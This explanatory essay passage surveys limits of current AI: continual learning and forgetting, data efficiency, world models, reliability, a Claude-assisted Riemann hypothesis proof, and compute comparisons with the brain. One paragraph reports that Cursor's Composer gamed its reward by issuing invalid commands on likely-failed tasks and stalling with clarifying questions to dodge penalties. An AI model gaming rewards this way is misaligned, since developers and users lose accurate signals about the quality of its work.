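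To get past the limit, developers let the system write notes to files or a database. When a new session starts, software searches the notes and puts the relevant ones into the context. This works well for a grocery list, but less well when it's hard to predict what will matter later or when the search misses the right note.

Patel thinks notes can't pass on skills at all. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he imagines a student who tries the saxophone once and writes down advice for the next beginner, who does the same. However many students follow, he says, none will play well on the first try. The analogy is persuasive for the saxophone, which needs trained muscles, but weaker for office work, where a good manual can help a lot. A language model also starts with far more relevant knowledge than a student who has never held the instrument.

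GPT-6 Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 with only its notes than when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which gives a rough idea of how much is lost in notes. The better method didn't change any weights either, which gives some support to Lambert. The games were short, so they can't show whether the method would still work over months.

### Why new training erases old learning

The remaining option is to keep training the model after deployment, so that experience changes its weights. What it learns this way takes up no room in the context and could include skills as well as facts. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material ruins the model's performance on old material.

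A tiny network shows how this happens. It has two inputs, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so the inputs (1, 1) give 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, which is what the network was trained to give. It is then trained to give 3 for the inputs (1, 0). The second input is zero, so the second weight has no effect on the error, and training changes only the first weight, which rises from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new answer right, but the inputs (1, 1) give 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

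The network could have learned both examples, because weights of 3 and −1 would get both right. Training didn't reach those weights because it used only the new example. If the training data had also included the old example, its growing error would have pushed the second weight down to −1. The same problem arises in large models because many facts and skills share the same weights, even though there are billions of them.

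A common remedy is therefore to continue training on the new material mixed with a sample of the old data. Transformer's article says that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material, which a reader rightly objected exaggerates current practice. The remedy still requires computation, and the developer has to keep suitable old data.

Another remedy, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million in all, LoRA at rank 16 trains two thin blocks, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two thin blocks contain about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of the original block's total. The original weights stay intact as long as the add-on remains separate, but an add-on this small can't hold large changes in skill.

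The brain seems to reduce the problem by dividing the work between two regions. *Transformer* describes how the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores new memories in patterns of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes gradually.

### What the experiments of 2025 and 2026 found

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of forgetting. They taught a small open model, Qwen3-4B, twenty invented facts one at a time, merging each change into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions were new to the model, and some required it to use the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

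After training on just the bare statement of each fact in two formats, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, such as rewordings, questions with answers and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. The original model got 91% when the relevant fact was in its prompt. That score comes from more lenient marking, so the true difference is somewhat smaller, but reading the fact in the prompt still worked much better than having learned it earlier in training.

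The team then separated the training of an early fact from the training of the ten facts that came after it:

| Training of the early fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The percentages show how often the model answered questions about the early fact correctly at the end. Whether it retained that fact depended almost entirely on how it learned the later ones. Careless later training can therefore destroy an important lesson even if that lesson was taught carefully.

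O'Neill and colleagues also found 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact but still gave the sentence stating it a higher probability than before it had learned the fact. It typically kept 69% of the original increase. Better methods may be able to recover such facts, but a fact that the model can't apply is of no use to a user. One method for keeping successive updates from interfering with each other made no clear difference, at 46.7% with it and 44.4% without.

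The test may understate what the best current systems can do. The models were small, most of the facts contradicted what the models had already learned, and the later training didn't use the most common remedy for forgetting, which is to repeat the earlier facts. But the test was also easy in one respect, because it covered only twenty single facts, while a new employee learns thousands, along with skills that nobody can put in a sentence.

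Other teams have had models edit weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a November experiment with a model of 27 billion weights. The model was given its own weights, graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace without training tools. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In the main series, the model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. Smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. An MIT group had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, raising that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

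Those gains are large for such small changes, but they aren't continual learning. Every session in the first experiment started from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated, and the experiment didn't test whether a tenth edit would undo the first.

Google has tried changing the network's design. Its Titans architecture adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably makes a model "forget a little bit less".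 He thinks a human-like learner would also have to gather its own training data and work out for itself which problem it was trying to solve. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field concentrated for years on what turned out to be the wrong problems, and that people are still better at continual learning than AI.

### Whether any deployed system learns continually

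Some AI systems do partly learn from use after their release. The closest well-documented case among language models is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs tests to catch any decline and releases the new version.

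Cursor reports that Composer 1.5's code edits became 2.28% more likely to survive in the user's project, and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to avoid penalties without writing better code. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer began to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

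Composer's weights do improve after deployment, but they are updated from the pooled behaviour of many users, which makes it a slightly better coder for everyone. It wouldn't pass the balance-sheet test, because one person's correction has almost no influence on an update of that size. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would come closer to passing.

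Continual learning is more common outside language models. Transformer counts the algorithms that choose posts on social media as a partial example, since they adapt to each user in real time. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without forgetting those still in production, and cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives. The task stayed the same, however, and only the products changed. No general-purpose system seems to have been publicly shown to keep individual lessons in its weights for months and get better at unfamiliar work.

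Forecasts differ widely on when AI models will be able to learn continually. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Patel expected companies to release something called continual learning that year, but human-level ability to take another five to ten years, and his later essay still treats that ability as yet to come. Khoja and Hiscott think the breakthrough would have to be about as large as the first reasoning models, and smaller than the invention of pretrained transformers. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that forgetting is "totally curable", though he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually.

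*Continual Learning* goes too far in arguing that nobody can forecast this at all. Its reason is that a score that has stayed at zero has no trend, but the zeros come from two models, the newer from 2025, on a test with only ten points, which can easily miss early progress. The 46% that O'Neill and colleagues measured is a finer-grained starting point, and if other teams repeat their test with larger models and better methods, a trend may appear within a year or two.

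### Words, images and the child's advantage

Patel's complaint that models need a special training programme for every small skill is partly about sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Models are usually compared with children on this. A child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, so fewer than 10^8 by the early teens. Developers train large language models on more than 10^13 tokens, or roughly 7.5 × 10^12 words, which is about 75,000 times as many. Even at 7 million words a year, a child would need about a million years to hear that many.

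The arithmetic is correct, but the model and the child learn different things. The model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law, which no child can do, and part of the extra data goes toward that breadth. And the child learns from much more than words.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a critic of language models, has put a number on what a young child sees. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumes that the two optic nerves together carry about 2 megabytes per second:

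16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

At 3 or 4 bytes per token, 10^13 tokens of text is 3 or 4 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, the four-year-old has taken in about three times as much data as the language model, so the child no longer appears more data-efficient. If the model is trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens instead, the two have taken in roughly the same amount of data.

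LeCun's figure depends heavily on his assumptions. He assumes one byte per second for each of about two million nerve fibres, but in an earlier version he assumed ten, which made the total ten times larger. A more serious problem is that bytes don't measure useful information, since what a child sees at one moment is nearly the same as what it saw a moment before. LeCun replies that this redundancy lets a learner discover how the world is structured. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason, without any of those 10^14 bytes, so sight can't be what makes up for the shortage of words. The visual count is relevant to skills such as judging how a stack of plates will fall, but the count of words is the better guide for grammar.

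The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests the language part directly. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears, or 10 million in a harder version. Many test items pair two sentences, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks", and the model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. According to the organisers, the winning design of 2023 did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. A neural network can therefore learn much of grammar without trillions of words.

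Unlike a twelve-year-old, the winner still couldn't hold a sensible conversation. Early winners also went through the same text hundreds of times, which no child does, though the organisers limited entrants to ten passes in 2025. Presenting simple material first, as parents do, mostly didn't help. In 2024 the organisers found that scores rose strongly with training compute, so some of the efficiency with data came from using more computation on each word. No entrant that year beat the organisers' baseline models in the track that combined text with images, which counts against the view that adding images will quickly close the gap with children.

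Defenders of present systems often reply that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution did part of the learning beforehand. A fair comparison would then set a model's training against evolution and childhood together. The size of the genome limits how far this reply can go. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, and at 2 bits per letter that makes about 750 megabytes, only part of which concerns the brain. A model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, over 2,500 times as much. Evolution can't have handed down anything like a model's store of facts. It could have handed down a good way of learning, along with some useful biases, such as a newborn's attention to faces. (How much computation evolution used to find these is a separate matter.)

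So the reply explains why people learn from little data, but it doesn't show that machines can do the same. It suggests looking instead at how fast a model learns something new after its training. Astra's quick learning in the ARC-AGI-3 games is impressive by that standard. But its weights didn't retain what it learned, so a fresh copy without notes would have to work out the same game again.

Superintelligence may not need human sample efficiency where data is easy to generate. A program can check millions of attempts at a proof or a piece of code, so a wasteful learner only needs more computation. The comment under Patel's essay extends this to work in general: a group of AI agents might need a thousand times more experience than a person to learn a job, but tens of thousands of copies could gather it at once. With 10,000 copies, the group would need a tenth of the time that a person does.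 This depends on collecting the experience in parallel and then combining it in one model, which brings back the problem of forgetting. It also fails where experience is scarce or slow to gather. The commenter gives the example of war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Medicine has a similar limit, because adding copies can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

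## World models, reliability and original research

Memory and learning are only part of what critics say AI lacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked experts what stands between present language models and a system that could automate most cognitive work. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, turned the answers into eight indicators of progress. A summary from October 2025, AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, groups the shortcomings under six headings:

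| Limitation | Example from 2025 | What would indicate progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to check | Strategic decisions whose results take years to appear | Wins in judged competitions, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Staying on track for days or weeks | Longer task time horizons, including outside software |
| Complex environments | A vending business that Claude ran without making a profit | Better results in field tests |
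| Reliability | False statements made with confidence | Fewer errors in long chains of reasoning |
| Adaptability | Learning on the job | Models that update their own weights in real use |
| Original insight | AI-written papers that recycled existing ideas | Acceptance by leading journals |

AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough for AGI, and it warns that the report doesn't cover the full range of expert opinion. Even people who believe in scaling named these problems, but objections to language models as such are largely missing from the list. The list is also a year old, and the report's projection that models would complete month-long tasks by 2030 relied on METR's older, slower trend.

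### LeCun's case for a different design

The best-known objection missing from AISI's list concerns world models, which are internal models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Someone carrying a full cup knows roughly what will happen if they tilt it, without spilling it first. Yann LeCun argues that systems trained on text can't plan in the physical world because they lack such a model. They learn which words tend to follow which, and much of what people know about cups never appears in writing because everyone already knows it.

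One of LeCun's examples is a trip from New York to Paris. A language model can list the main steps, such as getting to the airport and catching the plane, because many people have written about such trips. But getting to the airport involves leaving the building, which involves standing up, which involves moving particular muscles, and nobody writes instructions at that level. No one could plan the whole trip as a sequence of muscle movements, either. A planner has to work at several levels of detail and predict the results of its actions at each one. LeCun thinks that learning to predict the next word won't produce this ability.

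He proposed an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A system that tries to predict every detail of a video will fail, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. In his joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each scene into a list of numbers, and a predictor forecasts the numbers for the next scene. The encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable. Training needs a safeguard, since an encoder that gave every scene the same numbers would make the predictions perfect and useless. To act, the system searches for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to its goal:

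choose a₁, …, a_T to minimise ‖F(E(x), a₁, …, a_T) − E(g)‖

Here x is the present scene, g is a picture of the goal, E is the encoder, F is the predictor and the a's are actions. The system carries out the first action, captures the scene again and repeats the search.

LeCun and his colleagues at Meta tried this on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. In laboratories it had never seen, the system picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, a good result for so little robot data. But people gave it pictures of the intermediate steps, so the experiment didn't test the planning across several levels that the trip to Paris requires.

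Robots built on language models have also made progress. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The robot's controller began as a model trained on images and text. So starting from a language model doesn't rule out physical skill, although such robots also need a lot of data from other robots.

### Whether language models already contain world models

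Researchers have looked inside small neural networks to find out whether learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of whatever generates it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it no board or rules, yet it almost always predicted a legal move. They trained a second, simple network to read the first one's internal numbers, and it could usually recover the colour of the disc on each square. When they edited those numbers so that a disc changed colour, the first network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. It was therefore using a representation of the board to predict moves.

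Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, and nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal. But the street map implied by the directions contained impossible streets, some of which ran over others. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. In a later study, a network accurately predicted the orbits of simulated planets. But when the team trained it further to give the forces, its answers implied a law of gravity that was wrong and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

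These results are compatible, because a network can learn a real model of its subject and also learn shortcuts that fail when something unusual happens. The training data seems to matter, since the taxi networks trained on random wandering handled detours better than those trained only on efficient routes. Good predictions in familiar conditions are therefore weak evidence of a world model, and changing the conditions is a better test.

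All of these networks were small and were trained on only one kind of data. Present systems also learn from images, and many get further training by acting in software environments and observing the results. GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games would be hard to explain if it had no predictive model of them. LeCun's argument is strongest for physical situations, where trial and error is slow and a mistake can break something. A superintelligence would need to handle these situations well to be good at engineering or laboratory work. It might do so partly with outside tools, since a system that can't predict how a bridge will bend can still run an engineer's simulation of it.

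### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a system gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of finishing correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. Many claims that AI can't be trusted with long tasks are based on this calculation.

The result changes a great deal if the system can notice and repair its mistakes. With the same 1% error rate, the chances of success are:

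| Share of errors caught and repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Catching 90% of errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many, if errors are independent and every repair works. This calculation is too optimistic about mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

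LeCun has used the same arithmetic against language models in general. If each token has a small chance e of introducing an error, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. But this holds only if errors can't be corrected, and reasoning models can detect and correct mistaken steps they have already written.

Measurements don't fit steady accumulation very well either. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a person. At a constant rate, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes, but METR's fitted curve gave 1 hour 3 minutes. The model therefore failed more of the shorter tasks than a constant rate predicts, probably partly because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks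 showed. Retrying won't help a model that fails the same task every time.

Long tasks depend most on a system noticing when something has gone wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test called SciResearch-Eval, in which equipment breaks unexpectedly while an agent is running an experiment. Only a couple of the most powerful models were sceptical enough to cope. AISI adds that models can make false statements because training rewarded them for sounding confident, not only because they lack ability.

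### Reliability in real work

AISI's example of a messy setting, Anthropic's Project Vend, is already out of date. In that project, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that a second version, with newer models and better tools, had mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, although employees could still talk it into bad decisions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports more recent estimates of how often the company's agents complete tasks from its researchers. The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Because these are real assignments in a large organisation, they are better evidence about everyday work than a benchmark would be.

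The rates also depend on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

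OpenAI has an interest in showing progress, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that some of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Even so, doubling in seven months suggests that the gap is closing quickly. A success rate of 46% is still low for work whose parts must fit together. If a project consisted of three such tasks and nobody corrected the agent, it would get all three right only about 10% of the time.

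### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In AISI's interviews, most experts agreed that AI systems failed to produce original insights of scientific value. The strongest evidence against that view came about a year later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which adds up 1/n^s for every positive whole number n, and which Riemann extended to complex numbers s (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). The function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis is that these other points all have a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, this would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. For example, there are about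 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and a standard formula for estimating their number would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

Alpöge published the proof as code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. In Lean, a statement is a kind of specification, and a proof is a program that meets it. A small piece of software called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

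The length of this proof, 17,374,215 lines, also shows why reliability depends on checking. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be about one in 35 million. With Lean, an author can find a faulty step, repair it and continue.

A program that runs without errors could still prove the wrong thing. Its author might have misstated the hypothesis or slipped in an unproved assumption. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, addressed both risks in a joint statement on 21 November, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints. They confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that version, which people wrote well before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled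 the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false result, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the result covers a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other functions.

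The evidence that the proof is correct is therefore very strong, and it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, which announced the proof in the week of its stock market debut. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing isn't a sign of doubt about the proof.

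### How much Alpöge steered

Claude's share of the credit is less certain, because the evidence is mainly Alpöge's own account. In that account, as reported in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), serious work began on 6 October, and by 20 October he was trying several approaches, including one based on the distribution of primes. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when a combination of existing methods worked, and the generalised version followed the next day.

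Alpöge says he set the direction, but Claude suggested important ideas for combining the methods and was far ahead of him by the end. Some of the mathematics lies outside his field, and he admits he doesn't fully understand it. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a complete account for human readers by December. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, was "super excited" about the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

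This doesn't show that Claude could have done the same without an expert. A good mathematician may have saved it months by rejecting hopeless directions. The proof also can't show how often similar efforts on other famous problems have failed. But it refutes the claim that AI can't contribute ideas of great scientific value, unless Alpöge's account is badly wrong.

Claude's earlier work on the zeta function is a reason to be cautious about forecasts. In August, another Anthropic employee, Jarred Sumner, asked an internal version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a known limit in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s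 AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the problem was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Both statements were reasonable, but the proof came about three months later.

### Why checkable work advances first

During training, a reliable checker can reward an AI system's correct answers automatically, as often as the developer likes. During a long task, it catches mistakes before later steps build on them. It also makes repeated guessing worthwhile. If a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, then 500 independent attempts give it a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and a perfect checker will find it.

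An imperfect checker is much less useful. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of the 500 attempts, about 5 will be correct and 495 wrong, so it will accept about 5 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. Somebody then has to work out which of the 30 are correct. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes this checking as a coming bottleneck for science, as agents propose ideas faster than people can validate them.

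Checks also differ in speed and precision. One independent checker accepted the full Riemann proof in just over three minutes. An experiment in AI research may need hours of computation and give a noisy answer. The effects of a business strategy may take years to appear and be impossible to separate from luck. If AI's performance depends on how well its work can be checked, it should do best at work like formal proofs and worst at work like business strategy.

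### Tests of AI research

AI research is a useful case because only some of it is easy to measure. According to second-hand accounts, Epoch AI tested in October 2026 whether agents could match a training method that people had devised, and the agents recovered at most about 35% of its gain. If the human method had raised a model's score from 40 to 60, the agents would have reached about 47 at best. The figure alone doesn't show whether they lacked ideas, time or computing power.

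Other tests with a clear measure of success give mixed results. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one processor to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The best agent scored 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions released by the models' developers, who had far more time and computing power. On one narrow skill, calling software tools correctly, an agent's version of a small Google model scored 89%, against 67% for the official version.

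In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon report that a system working for several weeks without human help came 8th of roughly 4,000 in a public contest to improve a model's reasoning. It scored 0.86, and the best human entry scored 0.87. This is the developers' own claim, but the score is on a public leaderboard.

METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and let each spend up to $10,000. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% speedup takes people about $2,500 worth of work, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents'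 ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

The agents did worst when they had no numerical score to improve. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on two unpublished papers. The researchers gave agents each paper's main question, but not its findings, and the original authors reviewed what the agents wrote. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rejected both.

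The agents read the literature, set up the software and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But they abandoned promising ideas after weak tests, often on artificial data, and spent less than half their budget. Their automated reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their conclusions when they should have changed direction. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they repaired few of the errors they noticed.

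Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. One reviewer, David Africa, also worked on the test and on AISI's report, so the test and the report aren't fully independent. The comparison with the Riemann proof isn't controlled either. Alpöge used an unreleased model for six weeks and steered it himself, while these agents had six days and no guidance. Their failure could be due to the lack of an expert as much as the lack of a checker. A better experiment would give the same agents an expert who could only tell them when to abandon an idea.

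Evidence from inside OpenAI suggests that agents still contribute more to carrying out research than to deciding what to research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for the main phase of training credited people with every central idea. Infobae reports a change with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. One researcher credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights, and another said that his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers working on later phases of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One interviewee had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

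### The abstraction barrier

A more basic objection is that AI may face an abstraction barrier. On this view, a system trained on human writing learns concepts that people have already formed and can combine them in new ways, but can't form the new concepts that a deeper understanding of the world might require. Before Newton, nobody had a precise concept of gravitational force, and recombining the ideas of earlier astronomers might never have produced one. If this view is right, present methods could produce a system that uses existing science superbly but never goes far beyond it.

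The Riemann proof leaves the question open. By Alpöge's account it combined existing methods, which is consistent with the objection. Early reviewers say a core idea was to carry over techniques from the Weil conjectures, related problems that mathematicians solved in the twentieth century. But human mathematicians also make many of their greatest advances by connecting distant fields, so if this counts as mere recombination, recombination can produce major advances. Whether the proof contains a new concept will become clearer once people understand it.

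Another reply, from Genewein and colleagues, is that systems can also learn from data produced by their own actions, in simulations or in the real world. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted strategic ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human play and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved more positions of the same kind than they had before. So a machine can form useful concepts that people didn't have. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes results easier to check than in many other fields.

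Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a more direct test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be hard to explain as the reuse of familiar ideas, provided nothing written later had leaked into the training data. If the system failed, the result would be less informative, because present models need far more text than exists from before 1911.

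## Setting machines beside the brain

Whether a computer has matched the human brain depends on the measure. A single chip now equals a brain in operations per second, but the largest chips hold hundreds of times less information than a brain, and energy comparisons can favour either. These comparisons apply to running systems, not training them.

### Operations per second

Most comparisons start from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to do what a human brain does, based partly on the number of signals that cross synapses each second. His plausible range runs from a low estimate of 10^13 to a high estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s, with 10^15 as the central estimate.

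An accelerator is a chip that does a neural network's arithmetic in parallel. NVIDIA gives the peak speed of its H100 accelerator as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but notes in the datasheet that this assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip numbers known to be zero. Without sparsity the peak is half as high, about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is almost exactly the central estimate for the brain. A cluster of 200,000 H100s has a peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That equals 200,000 brains at the central estimate, 2,000 if a brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, and 20 million if it needs only 10^13.

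Precision, the number of bits used to store each number, also changes the result. Numbers with fewer bits need simpler circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them per second, but it rounds them more coarsely.

| Arithmetic | Peak of one H100 (FLOP/s) | Brains at the central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 6.7 × 10^13 | 0.07 |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 1 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 2 |
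| 8-bit with sparsity | 4.0 × 10^15 | 4 |

Nobody knows which row to use, because the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. Low precision is good enough for many uses of language models. NVIDIA claims that its 4-bit format often loses less than about 1% of accuracy compared with 8-bit, though company slides by Tirumala and Wong (2024) list rounding noise and a narrow range of values among the problems to overcome.

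Comparing chip speeds at different precisions can also make progress look faster than it is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists the newer Rubin chip at 50 × 10^15 operations per second, a 4-bit figure about fifty times the H100's 16-bit speed. At 16 bits, Rubin reaches about 4 × 10^15, a fourfold gain over the H100.

### A model in use

A peak speed describes what a chip could do, not what a model needs. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) describes a model with 675 billion parameters, of which only 41 billion are active for any one token. The network contains many blocks called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Its successor, Mistral Large 4, has about 49 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and 50 tokens a second, one conversation needs:

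2 × 49 × 10^9 × 50 = 4.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The central brain estimate is about 200 times this figure, the high estimate about 20,000 times and the low estimate about twice. The assumed speed is realistic, since NVIDIA cites an April 2026 benchmark in which an H100 system gave each user 66 tokens a second from a different open model. However, the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which become a large part of the computation when the context is long.

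So the same chip can equal one brain while the model running on it uses a two-hundredth of one. Most of the difference comes from serving many users at once, which chips do because of limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. To produce a token, the chip has to read every active parameter. Suppose an H100 holds a simple model with 49 billion parameters, all active, at one byte each. Its memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading them all takes about 15 milliseconds, and a single user can get at most 68 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token would take only a tenth of a millisecond at peak speed, so the chip spends over 99% of its time waiting for data.

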